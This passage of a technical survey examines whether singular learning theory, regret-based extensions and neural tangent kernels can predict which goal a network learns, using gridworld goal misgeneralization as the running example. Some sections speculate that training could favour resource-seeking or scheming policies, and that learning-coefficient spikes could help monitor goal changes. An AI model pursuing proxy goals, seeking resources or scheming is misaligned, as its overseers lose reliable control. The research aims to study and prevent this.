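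They suggest that the switch may be possible but very unlikely at any one step, because the two solutions may lie far apart or be separated by a barrier of high loss. Murfet drew a similar distinction on AXRP. If two solutions are far apart in weight space, the outcome depends on the whole course of training, and we may learn little about it from the coefficients. If they are two ways of taking the next step from the same point, comparing their coefficients and losses gives a prediction that one can reasonably test on SGD.

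#### Stages in transformers

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues used the estimated coefficient to look for stages in the training of small transformers. According to Carroll, a co-author, in-context learning emerges in distinct, interpretable stages, which researchers can find by probing the local geometry of the loss without knowing in advance what to look for. The language models, which had about 3 million parameters, first learned to predict common pairs of words, then to use longer phrases, and then to copy patterns from earlier in the text. Murfet reported preliminary results in which GPT-2 Small, with roughly 50 times as many parameters, went through similar stages.

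This work shows that the coefficient tracks real changes inside a network. The researchers measured it during training but did not use it to predict which of two named solutions would win, so the work does not test the free energy formula as a way to make predictions.

Carroll and colleagues came closer in 2025 with transformers that learn linear regression in context, the task for which Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe it, training first approached the generalizing solution, which had the lower estimated LLC, and then converged on the memorizing solution, whose estimated LLC was higher. Singular learning theory predicts this order if the memorizing solution has the lower loss and more training acts like more samples. The order alone cannot show that the LLC is the right measure of complexity, since Wurgaft and colleagues predicted the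 same order from the size of compressed Python files. To distinguish between the two measures, someone would have to use LLCs measured beforehand to predict when the switch occurs.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) extends the same reasoning to grokking.

### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse argues that the theory's theorems, which he does not dispute, cannot explain why neural networks generalize, because a low learning coefficient need not mean a simple function.

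Skalse's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to x⁴. One parameter gives the constant term, a product of two gives the coefficient of x, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. The only data point is (1, 1), which many functions fit, including the constant 1 and x⁴. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient of the natural candidates, so the learner would select a needlessly complicated function.

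A commenter doubted whether the example works as intended, and a hand calculation supports the doubt. Specifying either function means fixing five polynomial coefficients. Each one adds ½ to the learning coefficient, whether the parameters must multiply to 0 or to 1. Both functions therefore have a learning coefficient of 5/2 and differ only in lower-order terms.

But the general point survives, and Lau and colleagues give a cleaner example in response to Skalse. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1:

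$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$$

Here f₁ is a simple function that returns its input unchanged, and f₂ is a long table of random values. The learning coefficient is ½ for f₁ and 1/16 for f₂. If the average squared difference between the two functions is 1, the model computes f₂ to within an error of one millionth over 42% of the weight's range, but computes f₁ that accurately over only 0.0125% of it. The function with the much longer program is therefore easier for this model to specify.

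Skalse thinks the problem arises because a Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior and on which function each parameter setting produces, and the theory leaves both unspecified. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any choice of either. Skalse expects low coefficients to go with simple functions in real networks, but notes that this is an extra assumption. Skalse would rather study directly how often random weights produce each function, as Mingard and colleagues did. Skalse also objects to the theory's reliance on unlimited data, since classical theory already explains why any well-behaved learner generalizes with enough data.

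#### The replies

Murfet answered that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than data can generalize at all, apart from some technical gaps. But Murfet agreed that the theory is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet added that the theory's present value lies in explaining sudden changes during training.

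Others conceded less. One commenter compared learning to light, which takes the locally fastest route through a medium even if another route looks simpler. On this view, complexity should be measured relative to the network's own loss surface when predicting what the network learns. The commenter was more worried about the difference between SGD and Bayesian sampling, which Skalse considers minor. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* argues that Skalse's preferred research is also learning theory for singular models and could be connected to the learning coefficient.

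Given Skalse's criticism, we can't conclude that a proxy goal has a low learning coefficient just because it is easy to describe in English. A goal that is simple for us to describe may not be simple for the network whose learning we want to predict. Measuring the coefficients of the proxy and the intended goal in that network avoids relying on how easy they are to describe.

#### How much data is enough

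A later critique, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that the free energy formula becomes exact as the amount of data, n, goes to infinity, but that its error could be enormous for a network with many weights and a realistic amount of data.

An example with a single weight shows how this could happen. Suppose the loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w². The second term dominates when w is very close to zero, so the true coefficient is ½. But the two terms are equal when w is 0.01, where the loss is only 2 × 10⁻⁸. With far fewer than 50 million samples, the posterior mostly covers the region where w⁴ dominates, and the weight behaves as if its coefficient were ¼. Using the exact value of ½ would overstate the penalty for this weight, and a network may have millions of weights like it.

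### Larger language models

Researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model (a network that scores another model's outputs) with 9 billion. Ji and colleagues observe that these studies had no independently identified mechanism to check the estimates against, and they set out to provide one in Pythia-1B.

The task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The researchers divided the network into 144 components and removed components one at a time to see which mattered. With this and other tests, they identified 26 that carry out the task. They then measured the geometry of the loss around each component at 154 points in training.

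The usual sampling method failed at this scale. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer sampled near the trained network. Pulling the samples back towards the trained network strongly enough to prevent this produced an estimate that reflected only the prior. Ji and colleagues therefore kept only samples that left the predictions almost unchanged.

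Within that region, the loss was nearly quadratic. At one typical setting, correcting for departures from that shape changed the estimate by about 0.03%, so ordinary curvature explained almost all of it. The estimate also never settled on a fixed value, because it counts the directions in which the loss is steep enough to matter, and a higher inverse temperature includes flatter ones. Over the upper part of the range studied, raising the inverse temperature a hundredfold multiplied the estimate by about 16.

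The measurements still contained some information about what the components do. In the final model, ranking the components by an LLC estimate gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the mechanism.

The lack of a fixed value is a serious problem for the crossover calculation, which needs a single λ for each solution. One can instead estimate the coefficient at many inverse temperatures up to n and plot it against the logarithm of the inverse temperature. It follows from the definition of free energy that the area under this curve can replace λ ln n as the complexity penalty. The two are equal when the estimate is constant. For two networks with equal loss and the same prior, the difference between their areas gives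 the log odds.

Ji and colleagues measured one component at a time with the rest of the network frozen. Comparing goals would require curves for all the weights together, because components that share a function have a joint coefficient lower than the sum of their separate ones. It would also require a trained network for each goal, with equal loss on the same data. For colour and shape in a small classifier, an experimenter could train a network on each rule by adding a few images on which the two rules give different answers, then measure both networks on the original images alone.

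## Applying singular learning theory to the goals of reinforcement learning agents

The free energy formula describes a learner that sees independent samples from a fixed source, but a reinforcement learning agent's actions determine what it sees, and it gets rewards instead of correct answers. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to such agents and tests some of its consequences in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, where reaching the cheese is the intended goal and reaching the corner is a proxy.

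### Replacing loss with regret

In the extended theory, a sample is a trajectory, the full record of one episode. A trajectory's return is its total reward, with later rewards counted for less. Its regret is the best expected return from its starting position minus the return the agent got. After n trajectories, a policy's posterior weight is its prior weight multiplied by e<sup>−nG</sup>, where G is an estimate of the policy's average regret.

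Many of the trajectories come from other policies, such as earlier versions of the same agent, so the estimate must reweight them. If a candidate policy is twice as likely to take the recorded actions as the policy that produced them, the trajectory counts double. Calculating the weights requires only the two policies' action probabilities, not a model of the environment.

With these changes, Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy is again about nG + λ ln n, where the local learning coefficient λ now measures the geometry of regret. Suppose a simple policy has more regret than a complex one by δG, but a coefficient that is lower by δλ. The posterior favours the simple policy as long as

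$$\delta\lambda>\frac{n}{\ln n}\,\delta G$$

At a million trajectories, n/ln n is about 72,400. A policy whose return per episode is 0.001 lower therefore stays ahead if its coefficient is lower by more than 72.

The theorem assumes that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position, which implies that an optimal policy almost always receives the optimal return. (The November 2026 version of the paper corrects this assumption, after Edmund Lau found an error in the original.) The assumption holds if every action has a fixed result and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails if luck can raise a return above the best expected return. For example, if the best option is a coin toss that gives a reward of 1 or 0, the best expected return is 0.5, but a lucky agent receives 1. The theorem therefore does not cover agents that trade shares or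 negotiate with people, because they face this kind of luck.

For a policy that is only locally optimal, there is a further condition: the random variation in the estimated regrets of the policy and a close neighbour has to be small relative to the true difference between their regrets. The simple, suboptimal policies that the theory is supposed to help researchers warn about need this condition, and researchers have to verify it case by case.

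### The gridworld

The mouse moves in a square of 11 by 11 cells with no inner walls. The mixing parameter α is again the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese. The discount factor γ reduces the reward with each extra step, so with γ at 0.98, cheese reached on the 20th step is worth 0.68 instead of 1.

Elliott and colleagues trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. They used four values of α from 0.4 to 0.7 and three of γ from 0.97 to 0.99, with about 25 random seeds for each of the 12 combinations. Because there are only 14,520 states, they could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

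The agents tended to keep to one type of behaviour for a long time and then switch abruptly to another. The table lists the three main phases. The coefficients come from 25 agents trained with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, a setting chosen because many of its runs went through all three phases. The returns are calculated from the rules of the gridworld for an agent that follows each policy exactly.

| Phase | Behaviour | Average return | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
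|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 0.35 | 29.5 | 6.4 |
| Corner-seeking | Heads for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lies on a shortest route there | 0.49 | 125.5 | 46.5 |
| Cheese-seeking | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 0.86 | 328.3 | 84.7 |

If training had stopped while an agent was corner-seeking, its designers would have had a case of goal misgeneralization.

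### Which predictions the experiment tested

Elliott and colleagues derived two predictions from the theory, and both held. The first was that regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus, which other researchers had already observed in reinforcement learning. The second, more distinctive prediction was that the coefficient would rise at each drop, because the agent would be moving to a more complex policy.

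The coefficient could still be an indirect measure of something simpler, but probably not of weight size or regret. It doesn't just track the size of the weights, which grew steadily without any steps. A statistical test on 23 runs rejected a linear relationship with regret, though it did not rule out a curved one. The final phase provides better evidence. In every run the coefficient gradually fell while the agent kept seeking cheese in much the same way, so it was responding to a change in the weights that barely affected behaviour.

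The agents did not always pass through all three phases. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, they went straight from drifting to cheese-seeking.

The paper also predicts when agents start corner-seeking, but not from their coefficients. It fits the number of training steps to the two settings:

$$\text{steps}\approx-180+688\,\alpha+\frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

This formula explains 99.3% of the variation and is never off by more than 9.1%. With α at 0.6 and γ at 0.98, it gives about 990 steps. But its three constants come from the same runs it describes, and it includes neither regret nor complexity. It also conflicts with the paper's informal expectation that a larger α would strengthen the incentive to stop drifting, since in the fit a larger α delays the change.

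### Calculating the switch from the coefficients

Elliott and colleagues did not use the measured coefficients to calculate a switching point in advance. The coefficients of corner-seeking and cheese-seeking differ by about 203. If the regret gap were 0.01, the switch should come when n/ln n reaches 20,300, which is at about 252,000 trajectories, or about 26 training steps of 9,600 trajectories each. In the run that the paper illustrates, the agent was still corner-seeking after 2,000 steps, or 19.2 million trajectories.

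The gap of 0.01 is invented, and using the real gap makes the forecast less accurate. A corner-seeker never moves right or down, so it misses the cheese in 71% of random placements. Based on the returns in the table, its regret is about 0.37. With that gap, the predicted switch comes at about 4,600 trajectories, which is less than half of one training step and more than 4,000 times too early.

One could reply that n need not equal the number of trajectories used in training. But the formula also predicts the order of the phases, which doesn't depend on how one converts between the two. Using the table's figures:

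- Corner-seeking overtakes drifting when n/ln n reaches 96/0.14, or about 690.
- Cheese-seeking overtakes drifting when n/ln n reaches 299/0.51, or about 590.

According to the formula, then, cheese-seeking takes the lead first, and corner-seeking never has the most posterior weight. But at least 23 of the 25 agents went through a corner-seeking phase. The formula leaves out constant terms such as the prior, which could change the order at such small values of n. If they don't explain the mismatch, either the estimates are not the coefficients that the theory requires, or training does not follow the posterior.

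The estimates are open to doubt because the disturbed networks were far from the small neighbourhood in which the theory defines the coefficient. The estimator's multiplier, nβ, was 1,000, so a coefficient of 328 means that these networks lost an average of 0.33 in return, nearly as much as an agent loses by seeking the corner instead of the cheese. The researchers chose their settings partly to stop the sampler from drifting into generic bad policies, which was a particular risk because regret, unlike a classifier's loss, has a maximum.

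Training may also not follow the posterior. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. The formula also compares local minima, and corner-seeking may not be one. A corner-seeker would earn slightly more reward if it became slightly more likely to step right when the cheese was directly to its right. If a small change in the weights can produce that behaviour, the agent is on a slope, though perhaps a gentle one, and how long it stays there depends on the gradient rather than on how much posterior probability is nearby.

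### Two goals with equal reward

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, both goals earn the same return, so the regret terms cancel. The odds then depend on n raised to the difference between the coefficients, as they do for two classifiers with equal loss. If n is 19.2 million, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 19 million to 1.

The measured coefficients are far too scattered to establish a difference that small. Among cheese-seekers the standard deviation was about 85, so the mean of 25 agents has a standard error of about 17. If the coefficients for both goals varied this much, estimating the difference between their means with a standard error of 1 would require more than 14,000 agents per goal. Each estimate took about five hours on a graphics processor, so that many agents would take about 70,000 hours per goal.

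Averaging may be the wrong approach. If the scatter is measurement error, averaging over more agents will reduce it. But if cheese-seekers really differ in complexity, the posterior will mostly consist of the simplest ones, and an average over the agents that SGD produced could be misleading. The falling coefficient in the final phase suggests at least some of the differences are real, because the same policy can have simpler and more complex implementations.

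#### Whether the goals occupy separate regions

The formula for the odds compares the neighbourhoods of two separate solutions, but the solutions for two goals may not be separate if training never tests the difference between them. For example, a network might have two weights, w₁ and w₂, and a regret of w₁². The weight w₂ affects only what the mouse does when the cheese is away from the corner. The mouse then seeks the cheese if w₂ is above 0.8 and the corner otherwise. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, every network with w₁ = 0 is optimal, so the optimal networks form one continuous line that includes networks with each goal.

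The learning coefficient is ½ everywhere in this valley. If initialization draws w₂ uniformly between −1 and 1, the odds of corner-seeking are 9 to 1 whether training lasts ten episodes or ten billion. These odds come entirely from the initial distribution, which appears in the constant term of the free energy formula. In a real network, some parts of the valley may have lower coefficients, and the posterior would then concentrate around them as n grows.

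An experimenter could look for such a valley by training one network on each goal and searching for a path between the two networks' weights along which the agent always earns the maximum return in training. If such a path exists, comparing the coefficients at its two ends will not be enough to predict the odds.

Elliott and colleagues come closest to this question in an appendix. They took agents trained with α above zero and measured their coefficients again using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where corner-seekers and cheese-seekers both have zero regret. When agents changed from one goal to the other, the coefficient still often spiked or its slope changed suddenly. So the estimate can detect a change of goal that reward in those episodes does not reveal, which could be useful for monitoring. But the estimates varied much more than before, both within phases and between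 seeds, and they do not report that either goal had a consistently lower coefficient. A spike during the change is also compatible with equal coefficients before and after it.

### Policies that acquire resources

Elliott and colleagues also suggest how the theory might apply to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all benefit from gaining resources and control. For an agent trained in many environments, the optimal policy recognizes each one and acts accordingly. But if acquiring resources works fairly well in most of them, a single routine for doing so may be simpler than hundreds of specialized ones. The posterior could then favour the resource-seeking policy even though it gets less reward.

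As a made-up example, suppose there are 1,000 environments, each environment's specialized routine adds 10 to the coefficient, and a general resource-seeking routine adds 500 in total. The general policy's coefficient is then lower by 9,500. If the general policy earns 0.01 less return per episode, the posterior favours it until about 16 million trajectories, and if it earns 0.1 less, until about 1.3 million.

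The researchers offer this as speculation and measure none of these quantities. The argument is weakest in assuming that the general routine is simpler. An agent that gains control of a factory in one environment and a bank account in another still has to know how to use each to earn the reward, so it may need many of the specialized routines anyway. Specialized routines may also share many components, in which case adding up their separate coefficients overstates how much simpler the general routine is. The argument also differs from the usual one about scheming, in which the schemer earns as much reward as an honest system. A resource-seeker that earns less reward loses its advantage eventually if training continues.

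### Steering which solution training finds

If two solutions have equal loss, an experimenter can try to shift the odds between them by changing the training data. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced a tool for this in neural networks, the susceptibility. In physics, a material's magnetic susceptibility measures how strongly it responds to a magnetic field. In a neural network, the susceptibility measures how the posterior average of some property of the network would change if a particular training example had slightly more weight.

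Researchers can estimate it without retraining. They sample disturbed copies of the trained weights, as they do for the learning coefficient, and record how the property φ varies together with the loss on the example, ℓ<sub>x</sub>, relative to the average loss L:

$$\chi_x=-\text{Cov}\left(\varphi,\;\ell_x-L\right)$$

If φ is the rise in loss around a solution, the susceptibility shows which examples would raise or lower that solution's coefficient. Patterning reverses this calculation, starting with the desired change in the coefficients and solving for the change in the data that should produce it.

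*Patterning* tests this on small transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly formed. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The nesting rule requires every bracket to close properly, while the counting rule requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data contain no strings on which the rules disagree, so testing a network on such strings can show which rule it has learned.

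The researchers measured susceptibilities in 30 trained networks and looked for strings that affected one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They then added similar strings to the training data, using only those on which both rules gave the same answer, and trained 100 new networks on each version. Accuracy on the held-out strings is near 1 for networks that learned the nesting rule and near 0 for networks that learned the counting rule.

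| Training data | Intended effect | Measured change in the coefficients | Mean accuracy on held-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are nested except for two closing brackets at the end | Make nesting more complex | Nesting rose, counting barely changed | 0.004 |
| Extra strings whose counts are nearly equal but whose order is badly wrong | Make counting more complex | Both fell, nesting by more | 0.497 |

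With the first set of extra strings, all 100 networks learned the counting rule. With the second, more networks learned the nesting rule. Both shifts were in the direction expected from the coefficients. This is good evidence that data on which two solutions agree can still affect which one training selects.

These results are weaker evidence for the theory's quantitative predictions. The researchers predicted the direction of each shift but not its size, and the second intervention worked through a change they had not intended. They suggest that the added strings were too large a change for a method that assumes tiny ones. A simpler explanation could also predict the second result. When a string's counts are nearly equal but its order is badly wrong, it is easier to reject by checking the nesting than by counting. A fair test would compare strings chosen by susceptibility with strings chosen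 by this simpler reasoning.

The method also requires starting with examples of both solutions. For the bracket task, ordinary training produced networks of both kinds. Someone who wanted to use it to make scheming less likely would need a network that schemes, one that does not, and good evidence about which is which.

In the same paper, the researchers changed how quickly a 3-million-parameter language model learned to copy patterns from earlier in a text. Giving the relevant words no weight almost completely prevented the copying mechanism from forming, and giving them four times the usual weight made it form sooner. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) finds that groups of patterns identified through susceptibilities in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model remain coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether the analysis would work for the largest systems.

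*Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies patterning to biases in reward models. It uses a local posterior, confined to the surroundings of the trained model, because the posterior over all weights may be spread across many basins. The calculation therefore applies to the model that engineers have, but the susceptibilities only describe how that model would respond to new data. They don't show whether training from scratch would end in a different basin.

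For reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues propose changing the distribution of starting positions. Their gridworld would allow a test much like the one with brackets. The cheese would be in the corner in every episode and only the mouse's starting cell would vary, so seeking the cheese and seeking the corner would always earn the same return. The experimenter would use susceptibilities to find starting cells that raise the coefficient of corner-seeking more than that of cheese-seeking, train 100 agents that start from those cells more often, and compare them with 100 agents trained on the original distribution. If more agents in the first group went for the cheese when it was elsewhere, a difference in reward could not explain it.

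## Using the neural tangent kernel to predict which pattern a network follows

Local volumes and learning coefficients predict what training produces only if SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner. The neural tangent kernel describes gradient descent directly for very wide networks, so researchers can use it to calculate, before training, how the trained network will respond to any input, including one on which two cues conflict.

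### From gradients to a kernel

Suppose a network gives the output f(x) for an input x. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much this output would change if each weight rose slightly. When the network trains on an example x′, SGD moves the weights along ∇f(x′), in whichever direction reduces the error on x′. The same move also changes the output on every other input x, by an amount proportional to

$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

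Multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products gives K, which is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK). If K is large for two inputs, training on one strongly affects the network's output for the other, and if K is zero, it has no effect.

In an ordinary network, the gradients change as the weights do, so the kernel changes during training. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stays constant throughout training and no longer depends on the random initial weights.

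Their proof requires a particular scaling, which divides the sum entering each unit by the square root of the number of units that feed it. A rough calculation shows why this matters. In a layer of n units, the gradient for each outgoing weight is about 1/√n. If each of these weights moves by 1/√n, the n contributions of 1/n add up to a change of about 1 in the output. With a million units, each weight moves by only about 0.001, which is too little to change what any unit computes. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights θ:

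$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

Many settings of the weights may fit the training data. With squared-error loss, gradient descent on a linear model finds the one closest to its starting point θ₀, so the kernel and the data determine the result of training.

### Fast and slow patterns

Every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output across the inputs. If the inputs lie evenly around a circle, for example, the eigenfunctions are waves. If the network's error has the shape of an eigenfunction, it keeps that shape as training shrinks it. Each eigenfunction has an eigenvalue λ (unrelated to the learning coefficient) that sets how fast the error shrinks. After training time t, a share e<sup>−λt</sup> of the error remains. By the time 2% of the error remains for an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 4, 37% still remains for one with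 eigenvalue 1.

Patterns with large eigenvalues also need fewer examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the learnability of a pattern as the average overlap between the pattern and what the network learns from n examples of it. Learnability is 1 if the network reproduces the pattern everywhere, and 0 if it learns none of it. For a pattern with eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub>, it is approximately

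$$\mathcal L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad\text{with }\kappa\text{ chosen so that }\sum_i\mathcal L_i=n$$

The constant κ is the same for every pattern and falls as n grows, so patterns with smaller and smaller eigenvalues come within reach. Here is an invented kernel with 18 patterns:

| Number of patterns | Eigenvalue | Learnability with 5 examples | Learnability with 12 examples |
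|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The learnabilities of all 18 patterns add up to 5 in one column and 12 in the other. Simon and colleagues prove that this conservation law holds exactly for kernel regression without a penalty on the weights (with a penalty, the total is lower). So no kernel can be good at learning every pattern. Raising one pattern's eigenvalue makes that pattern easier to learn and the others harder.

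The researchers compared the predictions of these formulas with results from trained networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. The tasks used three artificial domains and pairs of classes from two image datasets. The measured learnabilities and test errors closely followed the predicted curves as the number of training examples varied, and in one experiment the agreement held even with only 20 units per hidden layer. The researchers did not test convolutional networks or much larger datasets.

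The theory's predictions can differ sharply from those based on description length. The parity function, which reports whether an input contains an odd number of 1s, takes one line of code but has a very small eigenvalue in the kernel of a fully connected network. A bound that Simon and colleagues derive implies that it takes at least 524,288 examples to learn the parity of 21 binary inputs well enough to cut the squared error to a quarter of its initial value.

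### Two cues that always agree in training

Suppose every input contains two cues, a and b, which each equal +1 or −1. The intended cue is a and the proxy is b. In training they always agree, and the right answer equals both. The kernel gives the intended cue a weight of 1 and the proxy a weight of 4:

$$K(x,x')=aa'+4bb'$$

This is the kernel of a linear model with the output f = w₁a + 2w₂b. To fit an example in which both cues are +1, the weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would use only the intended cue, while setting w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5 would use only the proxy. But the gradient on this example is (1, 2), so if both weights start at zero, w₂ grows twice as fast as w₁. Training ends at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4, which is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights (the minimum-norm solution). The intended cue contributes 0.2 to the output and the proxy contributes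 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

If the cues then conflict, with a at +1 and b at −1, the output is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the network follows the proxy.

More training data of the same kind would not change this, because the two contributions are in the ratio 1 to 4 from the first step onwards. In singular learning theory, by contrast, more data strengthens the preference for the solution with the lower coefficient. An experiment that varied only the amount of data could distinguish the two predictions.

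A forecast of how often networks will follow the proxy must also account for the random initial weights. Training moves the weights only along the direction (1, 2), so the component of the initial weights perpendicular to that direction stays unchanged. If w₁ and w₂ start as independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the output when the cues conflict averages −0.6 across seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.54. About 13% of networks would then follow the intended cue. With an initial standard deviation of 0.1, only about one in 2,500 would.

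Suppose the cues conflict in 1% of the training examples, and the intended cue is right each time. Only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 fits all the data, and training eventually reaches these weights. But the correction needed for the conflicts has an eigenvalue of about 0.03, while the pattern that both cues share has an eigenvalue of about 5. Starting from zero, the network gets the agreeing cases right to within 1% after about 1.5 units of training time, but keeps following the proxy in conflicts until about 15 units. If the cues conflict in only 0.1% of examples, it keeps following the proxy in conflicts until about 150 units.

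If the share of distinguishing cases falls to a tenth, the switch therefore takes ten times as long, rather than the hundred times that Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives with α = 0.5.

### From a cue to a goal

In Cheese in the Corner, the intended cue could be whether a move leads towards the cheese, and the proxy whether it leads towards the corner. With the kernel weights above and a small random start, the theory predicts that nearly all mice trained with the cheese in the corner will head for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Simon and colleagues suggest studying problems like this, where a network could learn either a desired function or a simpler but undesirable one.

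To replace the invented weights with real ones, an experimenter could use the version of the task in which a network sees a maze and chooses the next step. The experimenter would calculate the untrained network's gradients on the training mazes and on a set of distinguishing mazes, then use kernel regression to predict the trained network's output on each distinguishing maze. This method doesn't require a programming language for describing goals or an estimate of a volume, but the experimenter still has to decide which outputs count as seeking the corner.

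The kernel may also explain why showing the dish in fewer input channels reduced misgeneralization in Cheese on a Dish. In a simple linear kernel, copying a cue into six channels multiplies its weight by six. If the dish appeared in six channels and the cheese in one, the kernel's prediction would favor the dish by 5/7 (about 0.71) when the two cues conflict. With one channel each, it would favor neither. But the agents in that experiment were deep networks trained by reinforcement learning, so a linear kernel can at best explain the direction of the change.

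### Tests with conflicting cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on artificial data containing two cues and tested them on combinations in which the cues conflicted. They made one cue easier to pick up by multiplying it by a constant. When both cues predicted the label 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less reliable. Similarly, an image classifier that could use the colour of either a large object or a small one relied more on the large object's colour, even when the small object's colour predicted the label better.

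The two-cue calculation accounts for only part of this. In a linear model, amplification matters only if the cues always agree or training stops early, because any conflicts in the data eventually correct the weights. Accordingly, when the cues agreed only some of the time, Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear networks but clear bias in networks with a nonlinear activation function. Their NTK analysis also predicts that a two-layer network with a common nonlinear activation will favour the more available of two equally reliable cues, and that a linear network will not. The analysis assumes very little noise in the cues and predicts which cue a network will favour, but not by how much.

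In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) measured the kernel on photographs of birds and trained a classifier on them. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. The network's learned labelling matched the patterns with large eigenvalues more closely than the true labels did. This fits the theory, but the researchers did not forecast what the network would learn; they inferred it afterwards from the network's test predictions. They also warn that eigenvalues may be a poor guide to how much a cue influences the final network. In their linear model, making a cue larger raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight.

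The best quantitative evidence about behaviour out of distribution comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021). Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived a formula for the error of kernel regression when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs. To test the formula, they used it to choose how often each of 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s should appear in the test data, once to make the error as low as possible and once to make it as high as possible. In both cases, real networks with 2,000 units per layer had close to the predicted error.

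The kernel can predict how some wide networks perform out of distribution. But Canatar and colleagues changed only how often each image appeared, and every test image could also have appeared in training. Testing on mazes with the cheese away from the corner is a larger shift if training never includes such mazes.

### What a fixed kernel leaves out

A network with a fixed kernel cannot learn new features. Suppose the right answer depends on whether two particular inputs out of 1,000 are equal. There are 499,500 possible pairs, and the kernel of a fully connected network gives each pair the same eigenvalue. By the conservation law, their learnabilities add up to at most n, the number of training examples, so learning the right pair halfway takes about 250,000 examples. A network that can change its features may learn which two inputs matter and rely mainly on them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes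 a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes an earlier proof that an ordinary two-layer network can learn such a rule from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. Predicting cases like this requires a model in which features change during training.

A goal pursued through planning is also hard to express as a weighted cue. The mouse in the example tends to move towards the corner because such moves resemble ones that were right in training. A mouse that planned to reach the corner would also find a way around an unfamiliar obstacle, even if it had to move away from the corner for a while. An infinitely wide network that starts with an output of zero responds to a new situation with a weighted sum of its training answers. This makes it unlikely to produce a plan that those answers do not contain, and scheming would require such a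 plan.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. Calculating the result of training requires knowing all the training inputs in advance. But a mouse that begins to favour the corner will spend more time near it, which changes the data and therefore the eigenfunctions.

### Fine-tuning language models

The limit on learning new features matters less in fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. The kernel then comes from the gradients of the pretrained model, which may already represent the relevant concepts.

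*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label, each turned into a fill-in-the-blank question. For example, the model read a film review followed by "It was ..." and chose between "great" and "terrible". The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression on four of the tasks, with 64 examples per label.

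| Task | Accuracy of fine-tuning | Accuracy of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| The topic of a news story | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| What type of question someone is asking | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel did about as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. In eight of them, fine-tuning consistently behaved as the theory requires. Without a prompt, the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with one. The kernel did badly on the task about types of question, where the prompt was just a colon.

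The figure of eight also depends on three thresholds that Malladi and colleagues set by hand. The kernel had to reach 90% of the performance of fine-tuning, and the linearized model needed to recover only half of the improvement. The third threshold limited how much the kernel could change during fine-tuning.

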